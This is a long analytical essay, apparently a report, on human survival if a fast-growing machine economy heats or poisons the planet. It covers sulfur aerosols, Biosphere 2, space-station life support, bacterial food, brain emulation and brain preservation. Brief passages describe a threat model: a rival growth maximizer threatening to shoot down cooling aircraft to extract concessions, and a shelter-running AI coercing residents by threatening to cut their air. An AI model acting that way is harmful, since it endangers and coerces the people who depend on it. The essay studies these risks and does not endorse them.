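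Elon Musk has suggested that a large network of AI satellites could prevent global warming by slightly adjusting how much sunlight reaches Earth, HeraldNet reports. The million satellites that SpaceX may now launch are far too small for this. Even if each were a solid disc 75 meters across that always shaded the Earth, together they would block only 0.0035 percent of the sunlight, less than a hundredth of a watt per square meter. A useful shade would need factories in space, and anyone who owned those could move their heat-producing industry there too.

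### Offsetting the heat of a growing economy

Aerosols could probably cancel the 4 watts of waste heat per square meter from an economy that used 100 times today's energy, but the next few doublings would be much harder. Ulrike Niemeier and Claudia Timmreck (2015) simulated injections of up to 100 million tons of sulfur a year and found that each added ton cools less than the one before. If *S* is the sulfur injected each year, in millions of tons, the cooling in watts per square meter is approximately

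65 × exp[−(2,246/*S*)^0.23]

The table shows how much sulfur dioxide would cancel the waste heat according to this formula, and what it would cost at $1,400 a ton. The last row is only a rough guide because it goes well beyond the simulated amounts.

| Energy use | Heat to cancel per square meter | Sulfur dioxide a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times today's | 4 watts | 50 million tons | $70 billion |
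| 200 times | 8 watts | 170 million tons | $240 billion |
| 400 times | 16 watts | 1 billion tons | $1.4 trillion |

The cost rises faster than the economy, about 20-fold while the economy grows 4-fold. But it starts so low that it would hardly matter. If output grew in step with energy use, even the cost in the last row would be only about 0.003 percent of output.

Side effects would limit solar geoengineering long before cost did. A billion tons of sulfur dioxide a year is more than 60 times what the Pinatubo eruption released, and all of it would come down as acid. At 1,000 times today's energy use, an owner would have to block a sixth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs to offset the waste heat, which would deprive crops of light and reduce the output of solar panels. By the formula, no amount of sulfur could cancel more than 65 watts per square meter, the waste heat of an economy using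 about 1,700 times today's energy. A sunshade has no such limit, but at about 6,000 times today's energy use, the waste heat would equal all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, so even blocking all of that sunlight would only keep the temperature where it is now.

Cooling therefore gives little extra time if growth is fast. Suppose a human-centered owner can tolerate 4 watts of added heat per square meter and cancels another 8 with aerosols. The economy can then grow to 300 times today's energy use instead of 100, but if energy use doubles every year, growing from 100 to 300 takes only 19 months. Those months could still matter in a close race. An owner who stopped growing for 19 months while an equally large rival carried on would end up a third of the rival's size. The aerosols would cost a few hundred billion dollars a year, out of an output more than 100 times today's. The owner could use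 the time to prepare its mines and factories in space.

The aircraft would have to be ready first. Canceling 8 watts would take about 5,400 of Smith and Wagner's tankers, and SRM360 expects that even the fleet needed for 1°C of cooling would take at least two decades to develop and build. Factories run by robots could presumably build planes much faster, but they couldn't speed up the stratospheric experiments needed to learn how the particles behave, each of which takes a year or two.

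Aerosols might help most during the first years of rapid growth, when giving up fossil fuels would be a serious handicap. A human-centered owner that burned coal to keep up could offset the 1°C of warming from all known reserves for about $18 billion a year. But it would have to keep the aircraft flying for centuries or remove the carbon dioxide from the air, and it would still have a lot of smoke to clean up and acidic oceans. A rich economy could probably afford to remove the carbon dioxide later, but an owner that lost the competition after burning the coal would leave people dependent on a program they might not be able to maintain.

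### Could an opponent stop the cooling?

A rival could defeat the program just by growing. Each time it doubled its energy use, the human side would have to inject several times as much sulfur, and after a few doublings that would no longer work. Until then, the human side's task is cheaper. A rival would need an economy about 100 times the size of today's to add 4 watts per square meter, which the human side could cancel for about $70 billion a year.

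Attacking the aircraft would be quicker. Tankers at 20 kilometers are large, slow and easy to see, and the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane at about that height in 1960. A missile costs far less than a $100 million tanker. The attacker could also bomb the airfields, and Smith and Wagner's plan has only four.

The defender can spread the planes over many airfields and keep spares, and would have several months to resume flights. These advantages should be enough against terrorists or a small state. They would probably fail against a growth maximizer as strong as the human side, which could destroy planes as fast as new ones arrived. If the particles had been canceling 8 watts and lasted a year on average, about 5 of those watts would return within a year of the last flight.

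The attacker would lose little, since its machines can tolerate more heat than people and its solar panels would get slightly more light. It could therefore threaten an attack to extract concessions. The human side could reduce the danger by shutting down its own factories, because waste heat stops when the machines do, unlike the warming from carbon dioxide. But it would then stop growing while its rival kept growing.

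## Sealed habitats: keeping people alive without a habitable planet

If the open air became too hot, toxic or infected for people, they could live in sealed buildings with machines that supplied air, water and food. Astronauts already live this way, with regular deliveries from Earth. Shelter is a fixed cost, so its share of output should shrink to almost nothing as the economy grows. But people might need shelter before they could afford it, and nobody has yet kept a group of people alive in a sealed habitat for years without outside supplies.

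### Biosphere 2

The boldest attempt was Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of greenhouses in the Arizona desert. (Its builders counted the Earth as Biosphere 1.) A private company backed by the Texas billionaire Ed Bass spent $150 million to $200 million on it before it opened in 1991. The company wanted to learn how people could live in space. According to Edge Effects' *Biosphere 2*, the builders also wanted a shelter where Bass and his friends could survive if the Earth became a dead planet.

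Eight people entered Biosphere 2 on September 26, 1991, and stayed for two years. The 1.27-hectare glass enclosure contained a small rainforest, a savanna, a desert, a marsh, an ocean with a coral reef, and a farm of about 0.2 hectares. Sunlight came through the glass, and an energy center outside supplied electricity, heating and cooling. Dempster (2008), in *Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties*, calculated that all the leaks in the enclosure were equivalent to a single hole 19 millimeters wide, and that leakage replaced less than 10 percent of the air each year.

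Oxygen fell from 20.9 percent of the air to 14.4 percent in about 16 months. At the site's altitude, that was like breathing at 5,300 meters. The crew could hardly climb stairs, and in early 1993 the managers had to truck in liquid oxygen.

The trouble began in the soil, where the builders had put too much peat and compost. Microbes fed on it, used up oxygen and gave off carbon dioxide. Plants can turn carbon dioxide back into oxygen, but these plants couldn't keep up, especially in winter. Strangely, the carbon dioxide level rose much less than the oxygen level fell. Jeff Severinghaus and colleagues (1994) found the missing gas in the concrete, which contains calcium hydroxide:

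Ca(OH)₂ + CO₂ → CaCO₃ + H₂O

As the concrete absorbed carbon dioxide, it also removed the oxygen in those molecules from the air. The reaction had reached 2 centimeters deep in concrete inside the building, but only 0.2 centimeters in concrete outside. The reaction also protected the crew, because without it carbon dioxide might have built up to about 2 percent of the air in a single winter.

The crew was also short of food. Silverstone and Nelson (1996), in *Food Production and Nutrition in Biosphere 2*, reported that the farm supplied about 80 percent of what the crew needed. The crew averaged 2,200 calories a day, lost 10 to 20 percent of their weight, and spent 45 percent of their working time on farming and cooking. Mites attacked the beans and potatoes, the glass and its frame blocked more than half the sunlight, and both winters were unusually cloudy. One wheat crop that got three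 times as much light as another yielded six times as much grain.

Ecologists who reviewed Biosphere 2 in 1996 concluded that, despite its large budget and almost unlimited outside energy, it had been impossible to build a closed system that gave eight people adequate food, water and air for two years. Nelson (2018), in *Some Ecological and Human Lessons of Biosphere 2*, replied that the designers had expected surprises and built it to study them. Nelson also explained why a small biosphere is unstable. Carbon stays in the Earth's air for about three years, but in Biosphere 2 it stayed for one to four days, so any imbalance showed up quickly.

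The experiment is good evidence that people don't yet know how to shrink an ecosystem. It is weaker evidence against sealed shelters in general, since a habitat that didn't rely on rich soil wouldn't have had the same oxygen problem.

Smaller experiments have come closer to self-sufficiency in air and water than in food. According to Silverstone and Nelson, the Soviet habitat Bios-3 recycled nearly all its air and 90 percent of its water for up to six months but grew only about half the food its crew of two or three needed. In a later 180-day test with four people, daily intake fell from about 2,600 to 2,000 calories, according to *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*, and the crew also needed packaged food.

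### Life support on the International Space Station

The International Space Station uses machines instead of an ecosystem. They collect urine and the moisture from breath and sweat, then distill and filter it into drinking water. NASA says the system has recovered 98 percent of the water, although the agency's overview, *Environmental Control and Life Support Systems (ECLSS)*, gives about 90 percent. An astronaut uses about a gallon a day, so deliveries must replace about 28 liters per astronaut each year at 98 percent recovery and 138 liters at 90 percent.

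For oxygen, the station splits water with electricity, which also produces hydrogen. A device called a Sabatier reactor can combine the hydrogen with exhaled carbon dioxide:

CO₂ + 4H₂ → CH₄ + 2H₂O

The station can split the new water again, but it vents the methane (CH₄) into space. Making one molecule of oxygen yields two molecules of hydrogen, while the reactor needs four for each molecule of carbon dioxide, so the hydrogen runs out after about half of the carbon dioxide has reacted. Dominguez, Reidy and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Electrochemical Recovery of O2 from Metabolic CO2*, put the limit on oxygen recovery at 50 percent and say long missions need at least 75 percent.

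The International Space Station gets its spare parts and nearly all its food from Earth. The crew keeps one spare cabin fan and one spare water separator on board, but no spare for the bulky heat exchanger, because a new one can arrive before the old one fails (Chen, Reuland and colleagues, 2025, *Unveiling the System-of-Systems Complexity in Regenerative ECLSS*). One breakdown can also cause another. If the air conditioner in one module stops, the carbon dioxide remover there has to stop too. NASA is still using the station to test life support for missions that can't count on deliveries (Brown, Toon and colleagues, 2026, *International Space Station as a Testbed for Exploration Environmental Control*).

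NASA spends about $3 billion a year on the International Space Station, and about 60 percent of that goes to transporting people and cargo, according to GAO (2026), the US Congress's auditor. The $3 billion works out to about $1.2 million a day for each of the seven people usually aboard, not counting what other countries pay.

NASA's prices for private visitors give a better idea of what the life support itself costs. In 2019 it charged $11,250 a day for life support and use of the toilet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA says you're welcome aboard the Space Station* (2019). NASA later acknowledged in its *Commercial and Marketing Pricing Policy* that the 2019 prices didn't cover the full cost. Under newer prices reported by SpaceNews, a day's food cost $2,000, while delivering food and other cargo and disposing of waste cost $88,000 to $164,000. A shelter on Earth could get its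 supplies by truck, so the station's total cost is a poor guide to what the shelter would cost.

### Food from bacteria

Some bacteria can live on hydrogen. A factory splits water with electricity and pipes the hydrogen and some of the oxygen into a tank, where the bacteria get energy by combining the two gases. They build their cells from carbon dioxide, ammonia and a few minerals. Workers then heat and dry them into a flour that is mostly protein. The Finnish company Solar Foods opened a factory in 2024 with a planned output of 160 tons a year. Other bacteria live on methane, and several companies sell them as animal feed.

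The chemistry gives a fair estimate of the power needed to feed a person on bacteria. Growing a kilogram of dry bacteria takes about 0.44 kilograms of hydrogen, which takes about 22 kilowatt-hours of electricity to make. A person eats 641 grams of dry food a day, according to *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* (Ellery, 2021). If all of it came from bacteria, making the hydrogen would take 14 kilowatt-hours a day, or about 590 watts around the clock. Ammonia, stirring and drying might bring the total to 750 watts.

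The same process supplies oxygen. Making a day's hydrogen for one person releases about 2.3 kilograms of oxygen, and the bacteria use 1.3. The remaining kilogram is more than the 0.8 kilograms the person uses.

Growing crops under lamps takes far more electricity than making food from bacteria. At the yield of Biosphere 2's best-lit sweet potatoes, efficient modern lamps would use about 11 kilowatts to feed one person. Better farming could reduce this, but probably not below several kilowatts. Making everyone's food from bacteria with solar power would take about 56 million hectares of panels, compared with 148 million hectares of land to grow the same calories as corn, which would ease the competition for farmland.

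People couldn't live on bacteria alone, because bacteria contain too much protein and their nucleic acids can cause gout unless factories remove most of them. Other emergency foods could supply the rest of the diet. Germany made edible fat from coal during the Second World War, and converted paper mills could turn wood into sugar. Florian Jehn and colleagues (2024) estimated that seaweed farms could grow the equivalent of 45 percent of the world's food demand within 9 to 14 months, even after a nuclear war darkened the sky. But seaweed needs a living ocean and wood needs forests, so neither would help for long if the whole environment failed.

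Juan García Martínez and colleagues have studied how fast the world could build food factories in an emergency. In 2021 they estimated that, with construction going on day and night, bacteria fed on hydrogen could meet 3 to 10 percent of the world's protein needs by the end of the first year. Their 2022 estimate for bacteria fed on methane was 7 to 11 percent, at a retail price of $3 to $5 per kilogram. At that price, 641 grams a day would cost about $2 to $3.

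The price is modest, but building the factories would be far too slow a response to a sudden disaster, since the world's grain stocks would last only months. Solar Foods' factory can make enough dry food for about 680 people, so feeding everyone would take about 12 million factories of that size, and people would have to build most of them before the food was needed.

### How much power one person needs

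Producing food probably uses the most power in a well-designed shelter, at about 750 watts per person. Another 250 watts should be enough to run fans, remove carbon dioxide and purify water. All of this becomes heat inside the building. An air conditioner that moves three watts of heat for each watt of electricity would use about 330 watts to remove it, and perhaps twice that if it were very hot outside. With some lighting and cooking, the total comes to about 2 kilowatts per person. Nobody has built such a shelter, and this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

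Biosphere 2 used much more. Ellery puts its average electricity supply at 700 kilowatts, or 88 kilowatts per resident, in addition to sunlight. The table compares the two with a shelter that grows its food under lamps, for a world population of 8.3 billion.

| Kind of shelter | Power per person | Total, in trillions of watts | Compared with energy use today | After 100-fold growth | After 1,000-fold growth |
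|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food from bacteria | 2 kilowatts | 17 | 83% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| Crops under lamps | 16 kilowatts | 133 | 660% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Like Biosphere 2 | 88 kilowatts | 730 | 3,600% | 36% | 4% |

Today the world could not house most people in even the cheapest of these shelters. Housing everyone in them would take more than four times the electricity the world now generates. If the buildings cost $100,000 per person (an assumed figure, close to the price of a small apartment with extra machinery), they would cost $830 trillion in total, or seven years of world output. In an economy 100 times as large, the same buildings would cost 25 days of output.

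How much a human-centered owner falls behind therefore depends mostly on when people have to move indoors. Suppose the owner and a rival each have half the world's energy. At today's scale, the owner couldn't shelter everyone even with all its energy. After tenfold growth, shelter would take 17 percent of its energy, and after hundredfold growth less than 2 percent. If the owner reinvested the rest, it would end up about 83 percent as large as its rival in the first case and 98 percent in the second.

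People could still live outdoors after a hundredfold rise in energy use. By the time waste heat made the outdoors deadly, the economy would probably be large enough to shelter everyone with a fraction of a percent of its energy. But much of that energy might belong to a rival economy. If the human economy had stopped growing at today's size while a rival heated the planet, shelter would take 83 percent of the human economy's energy.

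Mirror bacteria could cause an ecological collapse much sooner, when the economy is still about the size of today's and would have no time to build food factories for everyone.

### Could industry use up the oxygen?

In Critch's production web story, the atmospheric oxygen that people need gradually runs out. A sealed building can run low on oxygen, as Biosphere 2 did, but the Earth's atmosphere holds about 1.2 quadrillion tons of it. Burning coal, oil and gas uses about 39 billion tons a year, so the stock would last about 30,000 years at that rate, even if plants added nothing. Oxygen would take about 9,500 years to fall to 14.4 percent, the level that exhausted the crew of Biosphere 2. Humanity's breathing uses only about 2.4 billion tons a year.

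An economy that doubled its use of oxygen every year could reach that level in about 13 years, but it would run out of fuel long before then. Burning all known coal reserves would use less than 0.2 percent of the atmosphere's oxygen. The geochemist Wallace Broecker calculated in 1970 that burning all known fossil fuels would use less than 3 percent. If every plant died and rotted, the decay would use only about another 0.1 percent.

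Rock can also absorb oxygen, because the iron in it rusts. To bring the air down to 14.4 percent oxygen this way, machines would have to crush a layer of basalt about 75 meters deep over an area as large as all the world's land, and wait for its iron to rust. Digging on that scale would almost certainly make the Earth unlivable first, through heat, dust or poison. Oxygen loss is therefore one of the least likely ways for industry to kill people, and worrying about it distracts from pollutants that are dangerous in tiny amounts.

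### What a shelter doesn't protect

People in sealed buildings could no longer go outside without a suit or a vehicle, and they could travel only to places with another shelter. The many people who live mostly indoors now can still open a window or leave. The crew of Biosphere 2 had serious conflicts even though they had volunteered and knew when they would get out.

Most of wild nature would be lost. Biosphere 2 started with thousands of species, but 19 of its 25 vertebrate species died out, as did all its pollinating insects. At Biosphere 2's price per hectare, a glass roof over Yellowstone National Park would cost about a year of world output. A very rich economy could afford many such roofs but might still not know how to keep the ecosystems under them alive.

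Residents would also depend on whoever ran the machines to stay alive. In a sealed apartment of 75 cubic meters, one person's breath would take about six days to raise carbon dioxide to 4 percent, a level that American safety officials consider immediately dangerous. Without cooling, the person could die much sooner if it were very hot outside. An operator could control a city of such apartments without weapons, just by threatening to switch off the air.

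Nelson writes that the first crew of Biosphere 2 never sabotaged the building despite their quarrels, since all eight depended on it to live. People outside did not have this reason to leave it intact. In April 1994, during a second mission with a new crew, Bass had federal marshals remove the project's managers. A few days later, two members of the first crew opened the doors from outside and broke several panes of glass, saying they feared for the new crew's safety. Nobody was hurt, because the air outside was breathable.

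An AI running a shelter would not need the air inside it. Residents could protect themselves somewhat by giving each building its own power and life support under local control. Ellery recommends separate systems for each module of a Moon base because they are safer, whereas the space station concentrates its recycling equipment in two modules. Separate systems cost more, and they still need parts. GAO notes that NASA may have trouble getting key parts for the space station as suppliers stop making them ahead of the station's planned retirement in 2030. People in shelters would face the same problem if a machine economy stopped making pumps and filters for them, and they would have to start making their own before their spares ran out.

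## Brain emulation and bodily enhancement: reducing what people need

Instead of relying on sealed shelters, people could change what they need, either by making their bodies hardier or by giving them up and living as brain emulations, which are detailed computer models of particular brains. Hardier bodies would gain people very little time in a fast-growing machine economy. Emulated people could do without air, water and food, but nobody has yet fully emulated even a worm.

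### Hardier bodies

Doctors have already made a few people resistant to HIV. Gero Hütter and colleagues (2009) gave an HIV patient in Berlin a transplant of blood-forming cells from a donor who lacked CCR5, a protein that most strains of HIV need to enter a cell. The virus did not return. But lacking CCR5 protects against only one kind of virus, and people without the protein are more likely to fall ill from West Nile virus.

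Many Tibetans live comfortably in thin air because their variant of the gene EPAS1 prevents the thickened blood that makes other people ill at high altitude. But the world's highest town is at only about 5,100 meters, and no known gene lets people live without oxygen.

After a week or two in hot weather, people sweat more, but this helps only while sweat can evaporate. Daniel Vecellio and colleagues (2022) found that in humid air, healthy young adults began to overheat at a wet-bulb temperature (the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth) of about 31°C. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, no amount of sweating can cool the skin enough.

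Takuma Hashimoto and colleagues (2016) gave cultured human cells a gene from the tardigrade, a tough microscopic animal, and X-rays then did about 40 percent less damage to the cells' DNA. Nobody knows whether a whole person could safely carry the gene.

Suppose enhancement worked so well that people could tolerate 15°C of global warming instead of 12°C. By the simple formula for waste heat, an economy that doubled its energy use every year would use up the extra 3°C in about four months. Editing embryos would take about twenty years to produce the first hardier adults.

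### Mapping a brain's wiring

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulations from simulations. A simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. For example, a chatbot trained on a diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer would recall the memory or report that it had none.

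To map a brain's wiring, scientists harden the brain with chemicals and cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick, which destroys it. They photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and software follows every neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading.

The first complete map of an animal's neural wiring, published in 1986, was of a worm with 300 neurons. It took 15 years because researchers traced the neurons by hand on printed photographs, and it cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron.

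The largest finished neural map covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. It contains more than 166,000 neurons, and programmers soon used it to play the video game Doom, as Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported in 2026. Playing a game is weak evidence of accuracy, since somebody has to decide which neurons control which buttons.

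A mouse has about 70 million neurons. The largest piece of mouse brain anyone has traced is a cubic millimeter, about 0.2 percent of the whole, and by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 of its nerve fibers. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading it another $7 billion to $21 billion.

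That estimate already looks too high. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI software makes about a tenth as many of the most important errors, which cuts the cost of proofreading to roughly that of imaging. If this held for a whole mouse brain, the total cost would be $400 million to $600 million. *A Scalable Staining Strategy for Whole-Brain Connectomics* describes how a Harvard laboratory also solved the practical problem of staining an entire mouse brain for the electron microscope.

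*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost of scanning a brain falling toward $1 per neuron by 2030. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so at that price a scan would still cost about $86 billion per person, and scanning everyone alive would cost about six million years of world output. For a scan to cost no more than the $100,000 assumed for a place in a sealed shelter, the price would have to fall to about a millionth of a dollar per neuron.

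### From wiring to behavior

A wiring map doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another, because electron microscopes reveal few of the molecules that determine this. When researchers activated the worm's neurons with light and measured how other neurons responded, the signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also send signals outside the wiring by releasing chemicals that drift to distant cells.

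Scientists can fill some of the gaps by recording a living brain, but no one has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. In mice, the most anyone has recorded is about a million neurons, or 1 percent. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can't image the deeper neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect this limit to last. To emulate a mammal, researchers will therefore have to use the structure of its neurons to predict their behavior, after learning how to do this in small animals.

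Forty years after the first map, researchers still can't reproduce everything the worm does. The 2024 model BAAIWorm simulates the worm's body and 136 of its neurons, and the simulated worm crawls toward food in a realistic zigzag. Another program, trained on recordings of 284 worms, could predict a worm's neural activity only about 20 seconds ahead. Predicting several times further ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

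The fly models are more impressive. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) modeled more than 127,000 neurons of the fly's brain. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses that total, and fires if it crosses a threshold. The researchers tuned only one number, the overall strength of the connections, yet 91 percent of the model's 164 experimental predictions were correct. Most of these were about feeding and grooming. This is good evidence that wiring alone determines a lot of simple behavior. But the model's neurons stay silent until something stimulates them, and the model can't learn.

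In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body that walks toward food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. The Decoder reported the company's claim in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon Systems' own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more limited system, in which separate software trained to imitate real flies moves the legs. The brain model only steers that software, through a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands to a fly's body. The team set many of the links between brain and body by hand, and what the fly sees hardly affects what it does. By Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, the walking is a simulation.

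An emulated person might need a fairly detailed virtual body as well as an emulated brain. A 2026 map of the fly's entire nervous system suggests that local circuits in the body control much of the fly's behavior, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | What models have reproduced |
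|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Complete | Crawling toward food |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | Complete | Parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% traced | Activity in small pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than a millionth traced | Nothing from a real person's wiring |

Researchers have run models with nearly as many neurons as a human brain, but only to test the computers. Stanford announced a "digital twin" of the human brain in November 2026 and plans to train it on data that scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the twin is feasible or useful. A model trained this way could predict brain activity well and still not be an emulation.

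### How much power an emulated person would use

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that modeling each mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons took the same, emulating one person would take 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, enough to fill about 4,500 to 9,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips would draw 6 to 13 megawatts. The cheapest sealed shelter would use about 2 kilowatts per person, so an emulated person would need at least 3,000 times as much power as a sheltered one. If everyone alive moved onto such hardware, the chips would give off at least two-fifths as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

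Much better hardware must be possible, because a real brain runs on 20 watts. If energy efficiency doubled every two years, emulations would use less power than sheltered people after about 25 years. Greenblatt ranks emulation as cheaper than shelter, which makes sense for a superintelligent AI that could build such hardware, but people couldn't do this now. On today's chips, emulated people could save power by taking turns. Someone who ran at 1/3,000 of normal speed would use about 2 kilowatts on average but would live through only one day every eight years.

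The memory estimate could also be far too low. It assumes fairly simple neurons, and nobody knows how much detail a faithful emulation needs.

### Storing brains for later

Christiano mentioned putting people into storage as an extreme way to keep them alive. Several organizations already store brains in the hope that someone can later repair or emulate them. Traditional cryonics replaces the blood with antifreeze before cooling the body. The antifreeze draws water out of the brain, which loses half its weight or more, according to *Honey, I shrunk the brain*. A newer method first pumps in a fixative such as glutaraldehyde, which locks the molecules in place, and then adds the antifreeze slowly.

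The newer method preserves fine structure very well under laboratory conditions. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* shows samples from a pig brain that won the foundation's prize. Two neuroscientists traced neurons through randomly chosen samples and agreed that the wiring was intact. But the procedure had to start while the animal was alive. Nectome hoped to sell the procedure as a service that would kill its customers. MIT ended its contract with the company in 2018 after reports about how it promoted the service (Fortune, *MIT ends contract with Nectome*, 2018).

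Nectome has since adapted the method for use just after a legal assisted death. In *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, the company's founder writes that the pumping must begin within about 12 minutes after the heart stops. In a pig, the surgery took four and a half minutes, and the wiring again appeared traceable. Critch, who co-wrote the Human Fragility Argument, watched the company preserve a rat, had an outside laboratory examine its brain, and recommended a $550,000 investment.

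The results in people are much worse. Nectome's best human brain came from a man whose body the founder treated about 90 minutes after death, and the neuroscientist who runs the prize doesn't think anyone could trace its wiring. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* describes a brain that doctors removed about 20 hours after death. Synapses were still visible, but the tissue was full of tiny holes. *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains* reports that soaking a whole fixed brain in antifreeze, instead of pumping the antifreeze through it, takes about 10 months, and that freezing the brain too early damages the tissue.

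*Less Dead*, another post by Nectome's founder, claims that the method keeps enough detail to preserve long-term memories. Some evidence supports this. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brains show no electrical activity, and the patients wake with their memories, so long-term memory must depend on structure that survives without activity. But nobody has read a memory from a preserved brain, and Future Timeline (2026) calls revival highly speculative. When Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, the median estimate was a 40 percent chance that a preserved brain holds enough information for an emulation.

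Storing preserved brains is cheap compared with the other ways of surviving an uninhabitable planet. Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* lists a price of $45,000 per brain, and Harms's *Nectome* reports that Nectome offered early customers a price as low as $20,000. At $45,000 each, preserving everyone alive would cost about three years of world output, less than half the assumed cost of sealed shelters. After that, people would need only cold storage. But a trained team would have to reach every person within minutes of death, and people couldn't defend themselves or object to anything while in storage.

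### Hanson's economy of emulated people

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy whose workers are nearly all emulations, or "ems". Once one em exists, anyone with the file and some hardware can make another. Suppose an em engineer earns $50 an hour and the hardware to run one costs $1 an hour. Employers would keep making copies until competition brought the wage down to about $1. Hanson therefore expects most ems to earn barely enough to pay for their computing, and he expects most to be copies of fewer than a thousand exceptionally productive people.

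Ems would live in virtual surroundings, on computers packed into a few dense cities. The cities would need a lot of electricity and cooling but no clean air or farms. Hanson expects a typical em to think about a thousand times as fast as a human, so a month would feel like 83 years. The economy might double every month or so. People with bodies would live outside the cities, mostly on income from investments.

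Hanson's reasoning about wages is ordinary economics and convincing if anyone can copy workers freely. His weakest assumption is that emulation will arrive before equally capable AI. By late 2026, AI models already did a lot of skilled work, while the best fly emulation couldn't learn.

### Would emulation remove the disadvantage?

Emulated people wouldn't suffer from smoke, ozone loss or disease, and could survive any outdoor heat that their computers could. They would still depend on chips, power and repairs, but so would a growth maximizer's machines.

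Emulated people would still be handicapped by having a human mind. An AI built for engineering needs only the abilities that engineering requires, while an emulated engineer also needs the rest of a human brain. About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which mostly coordinates movement. Competition would push pay down to the running cost of an equally skilled AI, so an emulation that needed ten times as much computing would earn a tenth of what it needed to stay running.

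A human-centered owner could support emulated people without employing them. The cost would be fixed as long as their number stayed the same, and tiny with efficient hardware. Requiring emulations to do all the mental work would instead add a cost that grows with the economy. If the AI that does this work takes a tenth of an economy's spending, replacing it with emulations that need ten times the computing would raise total costs by 90 percent and cut growth almost in half. By the time a rival that kept using AI had doubled ten times, the owner would be about 4 percent of its size.

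Emulations might still be worth their cost in a few important jobs. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers the hope that they could provide more trusted human thinking during a critical period. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that an emulated person would be a mostly aligned AI, but warns that they would be very powerful and cut off from humanity. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that emulation research could first produce AI that borrows the brain's methods without copying anyone's values. This is a serious objection to rushing, since brain-inspired AI doesn't require the complete and accurate model that an emulation does.

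An emulation is also easier to steal than a person. A thief could run copies as unpaid workers, edit them until they obeyed, or torture them, and the original might never find out. Backups protect against destruction but make theft more likely. If each storage site has a 1 percent chance of being robbed each year, keeping copies at ten independent sites raises the chance of at least one theft to nearly 10 percent. Encryption would protect stored copies, but whoever controlled the hardware could probably still read or alter a running one.

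### Is the emulation the same person?

Many people would refuse emulation because they think it would kill them and create someone else. The simplest argument for this view is that a scan might leave the original person, say Anna, alive. Once her emulation started up, there would be two people with different experiences, and it would be strange to tell Anna that she could die without losing anything. Destroying her brain during the scan doesn't seem to turn the copy into her. Philosophers who think a person is a living animal reach the same conclusion, since the animal dies.

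The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this question matters less than people think. On his view, the important part of a person's survival is that someone in the future has their memories, intentions and character. An emulation could have all of these, and so could two emulations, even though they couldn't both be the original person. Parfit's view fits fairly well with how people value their own futures, but it implies that dying an hour after a perfect backup is hardly worse than losing an hour's memories. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 54 percent leaned toward regarding uploading as death and 27 percent as survival.

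### Would it be conscious?

Chalmers gave the best-known argument that a faithful emulation would be conscious. In his thought experiment, a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behavior never changes. If consciousness depended on living cells, it would have to vanish when a single neuron was replaced, or fade away while the person went on sincerely describing vivid colors and pains. Both seem hard to believe, so Chalmers concludes that the right pattern of activity is enough for consciousness.

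The philosopher John Searle replied to arguments of this kind that a computer model of a storm doesn't make anything wet. The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch argue more specifically against computer consciousness. In their theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, and the circuits of an ordinary computer affect one another very differently from neurons, whatever program they run. Chalmers' argument is stronger against Searle than against Tononi and Koch, because chips that replaced neurons one for one could keep the brain's physical layout, but software on an ordinary computer would not.

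Asking an emulation whether it is conscious wouldn't settle the question, since an accurate copy of a person would say yes either way. If emulations aren't conscious, a society that replaced everyone with them would have lost all its people without anyone noticing.

### Consent on an uninhabitable planet

Someone who has to choose between emulation and death can still give meaningful consent. Patients agree to dangerous surgery because they would otherwise die, and nobody thinks their fear invalidates their consent. If an accident had made the planet uninhabitable, offering emulation would be like offering that surgery.

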